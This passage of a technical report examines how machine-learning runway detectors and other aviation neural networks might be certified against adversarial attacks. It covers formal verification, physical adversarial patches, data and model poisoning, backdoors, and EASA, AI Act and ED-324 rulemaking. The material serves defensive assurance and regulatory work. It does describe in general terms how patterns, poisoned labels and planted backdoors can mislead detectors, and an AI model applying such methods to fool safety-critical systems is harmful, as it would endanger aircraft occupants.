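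When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some cases took days and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools decided all 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The tools proved that the networks satisfy the property in 139 cases and found violations in the other 47. A proof covers every combination of inputs within the stated ranges, and each violation comes with an example encounter that developers can examine.

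An attacker could exploit such an encounter by flying an aircraft into the required position or by forging its radio data. Forging the data is clearly IUEI, so the dispute over painted patterns hardly affects collision avoidance.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property. These bounds are useful for safety assessment, where inputs arise by chance, but they are weak evidence of security because an attacker can choose a rare encounter that causes a failure.

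### Landing and taxiing

Most early work on vision networks concerned faint changes to individual pixels. At Airbus, Theau and Ducoffe tested more realistic changes (*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, 2026). In their system, a neural network finds the four corners of the runway and a geometric program calculates the aircraft's position from them. They took 100 runway images, rotated them as if the aircraft were banking, changed the contrast, and searched for the combination that caused the largest error. They counted an error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure.

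The study compared three ways of searching for the rotation and contrast changes that cause the largest errors. One was a standard gradient attack, and another tried random values. The third, GeoRobust, divides the range of rotations and contrasts into boxes, discards those that can't contain the worst case under its mathematical assumptions, and subdivides the rest. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate changes in contrast, the median error found by the gradient attack levelled off at about 500 metres, while the error found by GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres within two seconds. With rotations of up to 30 degrees and extreme contrast, GeoRobust found changes that made the system fail on nearly every image.

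The standard gradient attack often did worse than random search. Over most distances, it could not reach a 90% failure rate even with 45 degrees of rotation. GeoRobust reached that rate with about 15 degrees at close range and about 30 degrees further out. An applicant who used only the gradient attack could therefore report that a system is robust when it fails in a steep turn.

These figures don't show how often the system would mislead a pilot. Theau and Ducoffe assigned an error of 5,000 metres whenever the network failed to find the runway, so some failures would only have blanked a display. The system was also inaccurate on unaltered images, with a median error of about 200 metres. But the experiment does show that an attacker might not need a pattern and could instead wait for a steep bank in poor light.

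Verification has made some progress on vision. *LARD 2.0* reports that Kouvaros and colleagues used formal methods to obtain robustness guarantees for a network that finds the key points of a runway. The 2026 competition included a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its designers put an image generator in front of the controller, so that four numbers determine each image: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two values for changes in the surroundings. The competing tools had to check whether the steering command stays close to that of a simpler model. Nine tools decided all 60 cases, proving 59 and finding a violation in the other. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a generator trained on ordinary taxiways is unlikely to produce an attacker's pattern.

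### Printed patterns seen from the air

Researchers have shown that physical patterns can mislead airborne cameras. *CBA* (2023) credits Du and colleagues with one of the first physical attacks on aerial images, using patterns on or near the target. In *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), a drone carries a printed pattern that makes another drone's network report a person at a false position the attacker chose in advance.

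Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured how much of an attack's effect remains after the patches are printed. With access to the weights of a YOLOv3 car detector, they optimised patterns to lower its confidence. They then placed printed patterns on or around three cars and filmed the cars from about 40 and 60 metres up.

Digitally inserted patterns cut the detector's score on a standard measure of accuracy from 56.22% to 5.98% with a pattern on the car's roof and to 7.46% with strips around the car. Printed strips worked less well than digital ones. The detector kept 43% of its normal confidence in one test and 75% in another, compared with about 15% in the digital version. Printed roof patterns were more effective on the street, where the detector kept 20% to 34% of its confidence, but in a car park it kept 21% to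 75%.

Woo and Lee's control test suggests that optimisation is not the main cause of the loss of accuracy, although they attribute most of the loss to it. A random pattern on the car's roof lowered the score to 20.01%, a drop almost three quarters as large as the one caused by the optimised pattern. Random strips around the car lowered it to 27.28%. A detector this sensitive to unfamiliar patterns might also fail because of an advertisement or a tarpaulin.

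The roof pattern measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. To look equally large to a similar camera one kilometre away, a similar pattern near a runway would have to be about 20 times wider and taller, or 24 by 17 metres. If it lay flat on the ground, the 17-metre side would have to be about 320 metres long, because the camera sees the ground at a shallow angle on a normal three-degree approach. An upright board could be much smaller, but airport staff would be more likely to notice it. As with backdoor triggers, a smaller pattern could still work in the last seconds before touchdown.

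### Evidence from attack tests

Attack tests can support both the robustness objective LM-13 and the security objective IS-03, but an attack may fail only because the testers chose a poor method. Theau and Ducoffe's results suggest that applicants should use at least one global search and compare every method with random sampling.

Testers also need to know how the defence works. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study in which researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and another in which researchers broke 13 published defences by designing a new attack for each.

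Adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data, is one of the few defences that have remained effective, but it usually lowers accuracy on normal images.

### Formal proofs of robustness

A verification tool calculates bounds on every neuron's value for all allowed inputs at once. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so the neuron is always active and the tool can replace it with the linear formula 2a − b. If the range included zero, the tool might have to examine the active and inactive cases separately. Three hundred such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations, so good tools use tight bounds to eliminate most of them early.

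The table shows what tools can now handle, with all figures taken from Ladner and colleagues. The last three rows give the share of test images for which a tool proved that the network's correct answer can't change, followed by the network's ordinary accuracy.

| Network | Input | Changes covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 neurons | 5 numbers | Wide ranges of encounters | 139 proved, 47 violated |
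| Taxiing controller with image generator | 4 numbers | Ranges of position, heading and surroundings | 59 proved, 1 violated |
| Collins Aerospace networks that predict the remaining life of a component | Sensor readings over time | In the robustness cases, 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40% | 45 proved, 17 violated |
| Indoor object classifiers, 4 and 6 layers | 32 × 56 pixels | Camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by about 0.00025° | 93 proved, 6 violated, 1 undecided |
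| Photo classifier, 7 layers | 32 × 32 pixels | Every pixel changes by up to 2 of 255 shades | 66% proved, 84% accuracy |
| Photo classifier, 7 layers | 32 × 32 pixels | Up to 8 shades | 35% proved, 57% accuracy |
| Wider photo classifier, 7 layers | 64 × 64 pixels | Up to 1 shade | 28% proved, 42% accuracy |

EASA's 2024 view that formal methods are limited to local evaluations still holds for images. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second moves 0.01 millimetres in about a seventh of a microsecond. The competition also includes much larger networks, one with 138 million parameters, and a simplified object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels. The detector passes if at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. A runway detector would have to meet a stricter property, because it could recognise the runway and still draw the box in the wrong place.

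The tools can also give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues found that 94 of the fourth-placed tool's answers, and one of the winner's, were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a proof may not hold exactly for the inference model. An applicant who relies on a proof would need to qualify the tool or confirm the result with an independent tool.

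### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing individual neurons, so it works for large networks. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, no change to the original image with an L₂ norm smaller than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter that answer. Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer under noise, p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a yes-or-no question, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

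For the runway detector, the question could be whether the network places the runway within five metres of a given position. Let pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let σ be 0.25. If all of 1,000 noisy copies give the answer yes, then p_A is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence. This gives

R = 0.25 × 2.46 ≈ 0.62

If the attacker spreads the change evenly over 262,144 pixels, the guarantee covers only about a third of one shade per pixel. If the attacker paints a pattern that covers 30 × 10 pixels and changes each by half the brightness range, its L₂ norm is

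0.5 × √300 ≈ 8.7

which is 14 times the guaranteed radius. Using 100,000 noisy copies would raise the radius only to about 0.95, even if all of them agreed. To cover the pattern, σ would have to be about 2.3, and noise that strong would hide the runway. At ten images per second, even 1,000 copies would require 10,000 network evaluations every second.

Smoothing or a formal proof could therefore support a claim about small disturbances under LM-13. Neither would be enough for IS-03 if the risk assessment includes a painted pattern. In that case, the manufacturer would need attack tests on the complete system, including some with real patterns.

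### Is a painted pattern a robustness problem or a security threat?

Suppose someone paints pale stripes on the grass to the left of a runway, and the detector then places the runway 20 metres too far left. One view is that this is a robustness problem within the ODD, because the aircraft is at a normal distance in normal weather and the camera works. The network should therefore find the runway whoever painted the stripes. This view has the advantage that nobody has to prove intent, and the random patterns in Woo and Lee's experiment support it.

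The other view is that the stripes are a security threat scenario. An ODD describes conditions that occur naturally, and a developer can test a representative sample of them. An attacker looks for the least representative pattern and can try again after the developer fixes the problem. The security process is better suited to such attacks because it considers the attacker's capabilities, includes refutation, and requires the manufacturer to reassess threats after certification.

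It is unclear from the definition of IUEI whether the stripes qualify, as with EASA's example of an image projected onto a runway. The table compares the stripes with a forged ILS signal.

| Part of the definition | Forged ILS signal | Painted stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional human action | Yes | Only if the painter meant to mislead aircraft |
| Unauthorised use of information or an aircraft interface | Yes, through the antenna | Only if the lens counts as an interface |
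| Forged data, which the definition includes | Yes | Yes, if a false scene counts as data |
| Physical attack, which it excludes | No | Yes, if the term covers changes to the surroundings |
| Electromagnetic disturbance, which it excludes | No, though jamming would qualify | No, though dazzling the camera with a laser might qualify |

The comparison with ILS is a good argument for treating deliberate stripes as IUEI. In both cases, the attacker never touches the aircraft, and a sensor converts incoming waves into a false position. The counterargument is that paint isn't electronic and nobody needs authorisation to appear in front of a camera. On balance, including the stripes fits the purpose of the definition better, but a manufacturer could use the definition's wording to defend excluding them.

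EASA avoids the problem by listing evasion under IS-01 and adversarial test cases under LM-13. It is sensible for the security team to be responsible for the threat scenario and the learning assurance team to supply the tests. If the stripes are not an attack, the same tests still count towards robustness.

### What happens if neither process claims the case

A manufacturer that worked only from the industry standards could easily miss adversarial inputs. In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* warned that the groups writing machine learning standards were covering unintentional errors but not attacks. It also said the existing security standards were insufficient for machine learning, and urged the groups to include security in the first issue of their certification standard.

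DO-356A leaves the safety aspects of physical attacks to aviation security documents such as Annex 17 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation. If the stripes on the grass count as a physical attack, protection against them would depend on airport security. But guards looking for intruders and explosives have no reason to worry about the stripes, and the attacker might paint them on private land outside the fence.

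Nobody would then be responsible for setting a limit on how far a pattern may shift the displayed runway, searching for patterns that exceed it, rating the remaining risk, or asking whether the attacker could also falsify the pilot's other guidance. After certification, nobody would have to follow new research on such attacks. If a pilot reported a false runway, the airline might file it as an ordinary display fault and not look for a cause on the ground.

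### Rating the threat when attacks transfer

Adversarial patterns can transfer between models, so an attacker's lack of knowledge about the aircraft's model is a poor basis for credit when the security team rates the threat from the stripes. Keeping the weights secret helps little if the attacker can build a working pattern on a substitute model.

The manufacturer can estimate how often an attacker without access to the detector would succeed. If a separate team without that access trains substitute detectors and designs 300 patterns, and none of them shifts the detected runway by more than the permitted amount, then the true success rate for patterns of this kind is below 1%, with 95% confidence. An attacker who has to paint a pattern without trying it first is therefore unlikely to succeed. But if 1% of patterns work, an attacker who can test 300 of them on a spare unit has a 95% chance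 of finding one that does. Access to a unit may therefore matter more than knowledge of the weights.

Not every attacker needs to be an expert in optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The equivalent at a runway might be to cover the real markings and paint false ones nearby.

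The team can still assign a level of threat if it relies mainly on things the manufacturer can check: how large an effective pattern must be, where someone could put it, how long it would stay unnoticed, and who can buy a unit. In the illustrative matrix, a moderate rating would be acceptable for the detector, but a high one would not. The team should record which events would make it reconsider the rating, such as the publication of a successful attack on a similar detector or the sale of used units.

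### Redundancy and the pilot

A second network helps only if the same pattern doesn't fool both. The probability that both fail is

P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given that the first has failed)

If 10% of patterns fool each of two networks and the failures are independent, 1% fool both. If 60% of the patterns that fool the first network also fool the second, 6% fool both. EASA asks applicants to check that items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors. Two networks may pass this check on ordinary images and still share weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, so the applicant should repeat the check with adversarial images.

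The detector could also check its own output. *LARD 2.0* mentions a vision system whose monitoring is modelled on satellite navigation receivers, which compare redundant measurements. Four runway corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the check could detect some inconsistent errors. But if an attack moves all four corners together, they may still match a plausible view of the runway from a slightly different position.

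*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) tests another approach, which adds a margin around the detected runway. The developer sets the margin from the detector's errors on a sample of images so that the enlarged box contains the real runway at a chosen rate. Like the generalisation bounds under LM-04, this guarantee doesn't hold against an attacker.

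Comparing the detector's output with a different kind of sensor is a stronger check. If satellite navigation and a database of surveyed runways put the runway 20 metres to the right of the displayed one, the system can blank the display. An attacker would also have to forge the satellite signals so that both errors match. But Theau and Ducoffe describe vision-based landing as a backup for when satellite navigation or ILS is jammed or unavailable. The comparison is impossible without satellite navigation, and jamming it takes less precision than forging a matching signal.

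The pilot is then the main remaining check. At five kilometres, a sideways error of 20 metres is an angle of about 0.2 degrees, which would be hard to notice by comparing the display with the view outside. At 500 metres the angle is about 2.3 degrees and much easier to see, but an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second is then about seven seconds from the runway. A pilot who has seen the display match the runway on hundreds of approaches may also have stopped comparing them.

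*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, recommends more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The detector's manufacturer could contribute evidence by showing pilots false runway positions in a simulator, without warning, and recording how many they notice and at what distance.

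## From guidance to rules: the AI Act, NPA 2025-07 and ED-324

EASA's security objectives for machine learning are still guidance, which the agency applies one project at a time. Two efforts could make them more binding. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, lists attacks on machine learning that regulators have to consider, and EASA plans to adopt its first general specifications for AI in 2027. An industry committee is also finishing ED-324, a standard for developing machine learning in aviation, but has left information security out of the first issue.

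### Article 15 and its route into aviation law

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk AI systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

| Named in Article 15 | Example for the runway detector |
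|---|---|
| Data poisoning: manipulation of the training data | An intruder moves runway corners through a labelling account |
| Model poisoning: manipulation of pre-trained components used in training | The developers start from a downloaded road network that contains a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples: inputs designed to cause a mistake | Someone paints stripes on the grass beside the runway |
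| Confidentiality attacks | Someone queries a spare unit to learn how the network behaves |
| Model flaws | The network recognises runways only by their approach lights |

This wording covers the painted stripes more clearly than the definition of IUEI does. Stripes meant to mislead the detector are an input designed to cause a mistake, and Article 15 doesn't require the attack to be electronic. Article 15 also covers downloaded networks, whereas EASA's objective on reused models doesn't mention tampering. However, replacing the finished weight file falls under the general duty to withstand interference, not under model poisoning in the Act's sense, because the file is no longer a component used in training. It is also unclear whether a dishonest employee counts as one of the "third parties".

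Article 15 does not bind an aircraft manufacturer directly. Instead, Article 108 of the AI Act amends aviation's basic law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139. The amendment requires the European Commission to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, when it makes detailed aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components. The detector would probably count as a safety component, since a false runway position can endanger people. Taking Article 15 into account is a weaker duty than applying it, so the Commission and EASA can decide how much of it to repeat in new rules and how much to leave to existing security rules.

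The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in phases. As adopted, its rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date. EASA's timetable matters more to the detector's manufacturer, because the requirements of Article 15 can apply to the manufacturer only through aviation rules.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

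Companies in other industries may be able to use a European standard to show that they comply with Article 15. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent a draft, prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*), to their national members for comment in May 2026. Its catalogue entry lists a publication date of 12 January 2027. Companies that follow the standard will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements only once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

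The draft has a section of measures for each of the five problems in Article 15, and further sections on testing. One covers the choice of attacks, the design of adversarial tests and the assumptions about what the attacker knows, and another covers acceptance criteria. EASA's objectives leave most of these matters to the applicant, so the draft could help the agency compare evidence from different manufacturers. CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure works, but accepts that some techniques won't be reasonably attainable for every system. In those cases, a company can use alternatives that it can justify in its documentation.

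The draft would not fit aviation without changes. It defines cybersecurity risk by the magnitude of harm and the probability of an incident, whereas DO-356A rates the difficulty of an attack. It also leaves conventional security, such as protecting the computers on which a network runs, to other standards. An aircraft manufacturer could therefore use the draft's tests for poisoning and adversarial inputs but would still need DO-326A for the risk assessment and the signature check.

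### NPA 2025-07 and the plan for new rules

EASA is writing its AI rules under a project called RMT.0742. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 of the concept paper as the basis, and divide the project into four parts. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) gives the planned dates:

| Part of RMT.0742 | Public consultation | Planned completion |
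|---|---|---|
| General specifications for trustworthy AI | Late 2025 | EASA decision in 2027 |
| General means of compliance and guidance | 2025 | EASA decision in 2027 |
| Changes to the rules for the aviation fields named in Article 108 | 2026 | Commission regulation and EASA decision in 2027 |
| Changes for other fields, such as airports | From late 2026 | Commission regulation in 2028 |

EASA can adopt the first two parts by itself. The others involve changes to regulations, which only the Commission can make.

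EASA opened the first consultation on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment.

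The proposal creates a single framework for all of aviation, from aircraft to air traffic control and training. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal classifies AI systems by how much authority they have and sets assurance requirements according to each system's effect on safety. It will initially limit how critical an AI system can be, and it rules out learning during operation. Organisations will have to define performance indicators and monitor their systems in service. These provisions continue the approach of Issue 02, under which the detector is a Level 1 system with fixed weights.

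A second proposal is supposed to link this general framework to existing aviation regulations. Until it does, EASA will presumably still have to apply the specifications to a certification project through special conditions or a certification review item, as it does with the concept papers. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the first notice as only the opening step of the rulemaking project. In September 2026, EASA gave Asian and Pacific aviation authorities a list of its recent AI work that included NPA 2025-07 but no second proposal. It still described the specifications as proposed and reported no outcome of the consultation.

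In one public reaction, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and warned against rules that might give AI even limited operational authority. This objection does not apply to a detector that only advises. But the association also wants AI certified to the same standards as any other aircraft system, and considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they process their inputs. That last requirement would be difficult for a neural network to meet, whatever the pilot's role.

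### Will the security objectives carry over?

EASA's public descriptions of NPA 2025-07 do not make clear whether the new specifications will include IS-01 to IS-03, the agency's objectives for assessing, mitigating and verifying the risks of attacks on machine learning. Some signs suggest that they will, and others that they will not.

The terms of reference point towards including them. They take Issue 02 as the basis and respond to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15. They also list Part-IS, the rules on organisations' information security, among the regulations EASA intends to amend.

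AIN lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the areas of focus, but not security. EASA described the technical difficulties to Halldale as unintended behaviour, transparency, uncertain outcomes, changes in performance, and data outside the intended operating range. An attacker could exploit any of these, but they all also occur without an attack. In its September 2026 paper, EASA again did not make security a separate theme, but suggested that authorities ask how an applicant protected its data sets and how it will detect cyber threats after deployment. This would be consistent with spreading security across other requirements.

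The choice affects some attacks on the detector more than others:

| Attack | If EASA relies on product security rules and Part-IS | If EASA carries over IS-01 to IS-03 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the weight file on a mechanic's laptop | The product risk assessment covers it | No real change |
| An intruder falsifies labels at the supplier | The developer assesses the risk as an organisation, but may not have to examine the network for damage | The developer must also show that its controls work |
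| Someone paints stripes beside the runway | Covered only if the stripes count as IUEI | The applicant should consider them as an evasion attack |
| Someone studies a spare unit | Covered if an analyst thinks of it | EASA's guidance names the attack |

There is a reasonable case for relying on existing rules. Product security rules already require the applicant to identify every IUEI risk that may harm safety, so separate objectives could duplicate work, and small companies already find the existing rules burdensome. A list of attacks in a regulation would also soon be out of date. But existing rules work best for attacks that security analysts already recognise, and the dispute over painted stripes shows that analysts may miss some. EASA could avoid most of the duplication by keeping the objectives short and accepting one risk assessment for both purposes.

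If EASA relies on Part-IS, it also has to amend a regulation that covers the organisations it wants to bind. Of the two Part-IS regulations, RMT.0742 lists only (EU) 2023/203. (EU) 2022/1645, which covers design and production organisations, appears in neither the terms of reference nor the 2026 plan's list of affected regulations. New duties added only to (EU) 2023/203 would therefore apply to the airline that loads the detector's weight file but not to the company that trains the network. EASA could still impose duties on that company through other regulations on the list, including the one on initial airworthiness.

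### Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03

EASA is extending its guidance to other kinds of AI while it turns Issue 02 into rules. It published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which carry out advanced automation while the human user is remote or absent. The announcement doesn't mention changes to the security objectives.

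These additions would change what an attacker can target. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and learns from a numerical reward. If a developer trained a network this way to steer an aircraft towards a runway, an intruder could change the simulator's crosswind or alter the reward so that landing slightly to the left scored best. There would be no labelled photographs to falsify, and no equivalent of the usual check on a supplier, which is to relabel a sample of the data. The developer would have to protect the simulator and the reward formula, and check both against independent references.

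Symbolic AI works with explicit facts and rules, such as a rule to abandon an approach if two position sources disagree by more than 20 metres. A reviewer can read such a rule and notice if someone has changed 20 to 200, but can't spot a similar change by reading an individual weight in a neural network. However, an attacker might find a situation that none of the rules covers, and a large rule base can contain unnoticed conflicts.

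Level 3 has the greatest effect on risk because it removes the pilot as a check. Suppose pilots notice 80% of false runway positions in time to correct them. If the same detector guided an aircraft with no pilot watching, five times as many successful attacks would lead to a wrong flight path. The severity would probably rise too, which could require a higher assurance level than EASA currently accepts.

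RMT.0742 builds on Issue 02, so these additions will probably not be in the first rules. An applicant with a reinforcement learning system will therefore have to rely on guidance for longer than the detector's manufacturer will.

### ED-324 and the standard for machine learning

Regulators usually leave technical detail to standards, as they did with DO-178C. For machine learning, EUROCAE's Working Group 114 and SAE International's G-34 committee have been developing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. They first published a statement of concerns, AIR6988, in April 2021. Its central concern was that people can't directly understand the design of a trained model or trace its details back to what the system should do.

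*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by SAE International and EUROCAE for an FAA meeting, reports that the first SAE ballot ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and that EUROCAE opened a 45-day public consultation on 1 August. At that time the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. In October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

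The first issue covers models that are trained on labelled data and don't change in operation, up to DAL C. The runway detector fits this scope. Like EASA, the committee uses a W-shaped process, treats a model and its data processing as one constituent, and leaves implementation to DO-178C or DO-254.

Information security is outside the scope, although the Aerospace Industries Association had urged including it. WG-114 approved a separate security subgroup, SG9, in July 2025. The subgroup planned a gap analysis and discussions with the authorities and other standards committees. EUROCAE lists a separate report on information security concerns, also due on 31 December 2026.

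The report will assess concerns, as AIR6988 did for machine learning in general, so it may not give applicants a method to follow. The current target date for ED-324 is more than five and a half years after AIR6988. If security guidance followed the report by the same interval, it would arrive in 2032. It could come sooner because the subgroup can build on DO-356A, while the main committee had to invent much of its process.

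Leaving out security also affects ED-324's assumptions about hardware. SAE International and EUROCAE say the draft treats supporting hardware, including graphics processors and memory, as "random hardware", which presumably means hardware that fails at random. That is a normal assumption for safety, but in experiments with flipped memory bits, random changes to the weights were mostly harmless, while a single chosen change could plant a backdoor. A manufacturer could therefore make a sound safety case for the detector's memory under ED-324 and still have no defence against a deliberate attack on it.

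The committee also equates safety in machine learning with meeting agreed performance thresholds. This has the same weakness as relying on a test set, because a backdoored detector can meet every threshold on ordinary images.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The United States started from individual products, while Europe wrote general guidance first (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). The FAA agrees a method of compliance with each applicant and records it in an issue paper, which resembles EASA's certification review item. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out seven principles, including starting with less critical functions, separating fixed models from those that keep learning, and relying on industry standards. None of the principles specifically concerns attackers.

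The best-known example is a function by Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins chose a DAL D function so that it and the FAA could, with little risk, work out what evidence was necessary. Collins described the network and its operating range, the training data and process, and the test results, and the FAA approved the resulting issue paper.

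This precedent is of limited use for the runway detector. The altitude network imitates an existing algorithm, so Collins could in principle run that algorithm to find the right answer for any input. Collins could also use it to generate its own training data, which would leave no outside labeller for an intruder to exploit. The runway detector has no such algorithm behind it. It depends on photographs and labels from a supplier, and its input comes from a scene that strangers can change.

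The FAA has reservations about ED-324 because the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and says less about how to evaluate the finished product. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency has described six characteristics for which applicants will need requirements and evidence:

| Characteristic | Meaning | What an attack on the detector could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement between the output and the expected output in the data | Poisoned labels make a wrong output look precise |
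| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operating range | A backdoor appears only with its trigger |
| Expected error | Statistical error in use | The attacker chooses a rare bad case |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | A network can be confidently wrong |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes slightly | Random tests miss the worst direction |
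| Data completeness | Data covering all valid inputs | The trigger is not one of the listed conditions |

Sensitivity comes closest to a security requirement, but the result depends on how the applicant measures it. Random changes of one shade per pixel may barely move the displayed runway, while changes of the same size chosen by an attacker can move it many metres. An applicant could report either result as the detector's sensitivity. If the FAA asked for the largest change in output that a capable search can find, the requirement would also cover many adversarial inputs.

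Security needs evidence about both the process and the product. Tests on the finished detector can reveal that a pattern beside the runway shifts the display, which even perfect development records would not show. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant certain backdoors that no efficient test will find, so the manufacturer has to control who trains the network and how. Demonstrating that control requires the process evidence that the FAA finds overemphasised in ED-324.

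EASA's main worry about ED-324 is time, since the agency needs a standard to support RMT.0742. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, want EASA and the FAA to recognise the standard and accept each other's findings. They warn that companies might otherwise have to certify the same system twice, at a cost that could keep machine learning out of aircraft. Their employers would benefit directly from a common process, but the cost of duplicate work is real. A common process would improve security only if it covered attacks. If EASA carried over its security objectives and the FAA asked for nothing similar, a company seeking approval from both would still have to meet the European objectives, while one that sold only in the United States could skip them.

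### Should security have its own document?

The strongest practical reason to keep security out of ED-324 is to avoid delay. The draft attracted about 1,800 comments in one ballot even without security, and further delay would leave EASA's 2027 specifications without an industry standard to support them. Security also needs different experts, which was one reason the industry created DO-326 instead of expanding DO-178. A separate document can also be updated for new attacks without reopening ED-324, though this advantage is partly theoretical because EUROCAE took ten years to revise ED-202A.

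The main argument against separation is that developers make some security decisions early and can't easily reverse them. Suppose the detector's manufacturer finishes its work under ED-324, with one supplier labelling both the training and test photographs. A security analyst then points out that an intruder at this supplier could have altered both sets. At one minute per photograph, another company would need about 330 hours to relabel 20,000 test photographs. If the new labels revealed poisoning, the manufacturer would have to repair the training data, retrain the network and repeat the tests.

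Separate work could also leave a gap at conversion. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers can confirm the installed model matches the trained one only after integrating it into the larger system or software. Security testers need to search for triggers at the same point, because some backdoors become active only during conversion. If ED-324 requires only a check that conversion has preserved performance, the team could do this with ordinary images and release the equipment before anyone had looked for an attack.

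A separate document can work if ED-324 specifies when developers should involve the security team. ED-324 could do this without describing attacks or defences. It could require developers to take security requirements into account before they collect data, to send derived requirements to the security analysts (which DO-178C does not require) as well as the safety analysts, and to make the converted model available for adversarial tests.

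EASA can already close this gap with a certification review item for a detector project that starts before its specifications take effect. It could accept the ED-324 process for learning assurance and add IS-01 to IS-03 for attacks, with the points of contact between the two teams written into the plan.
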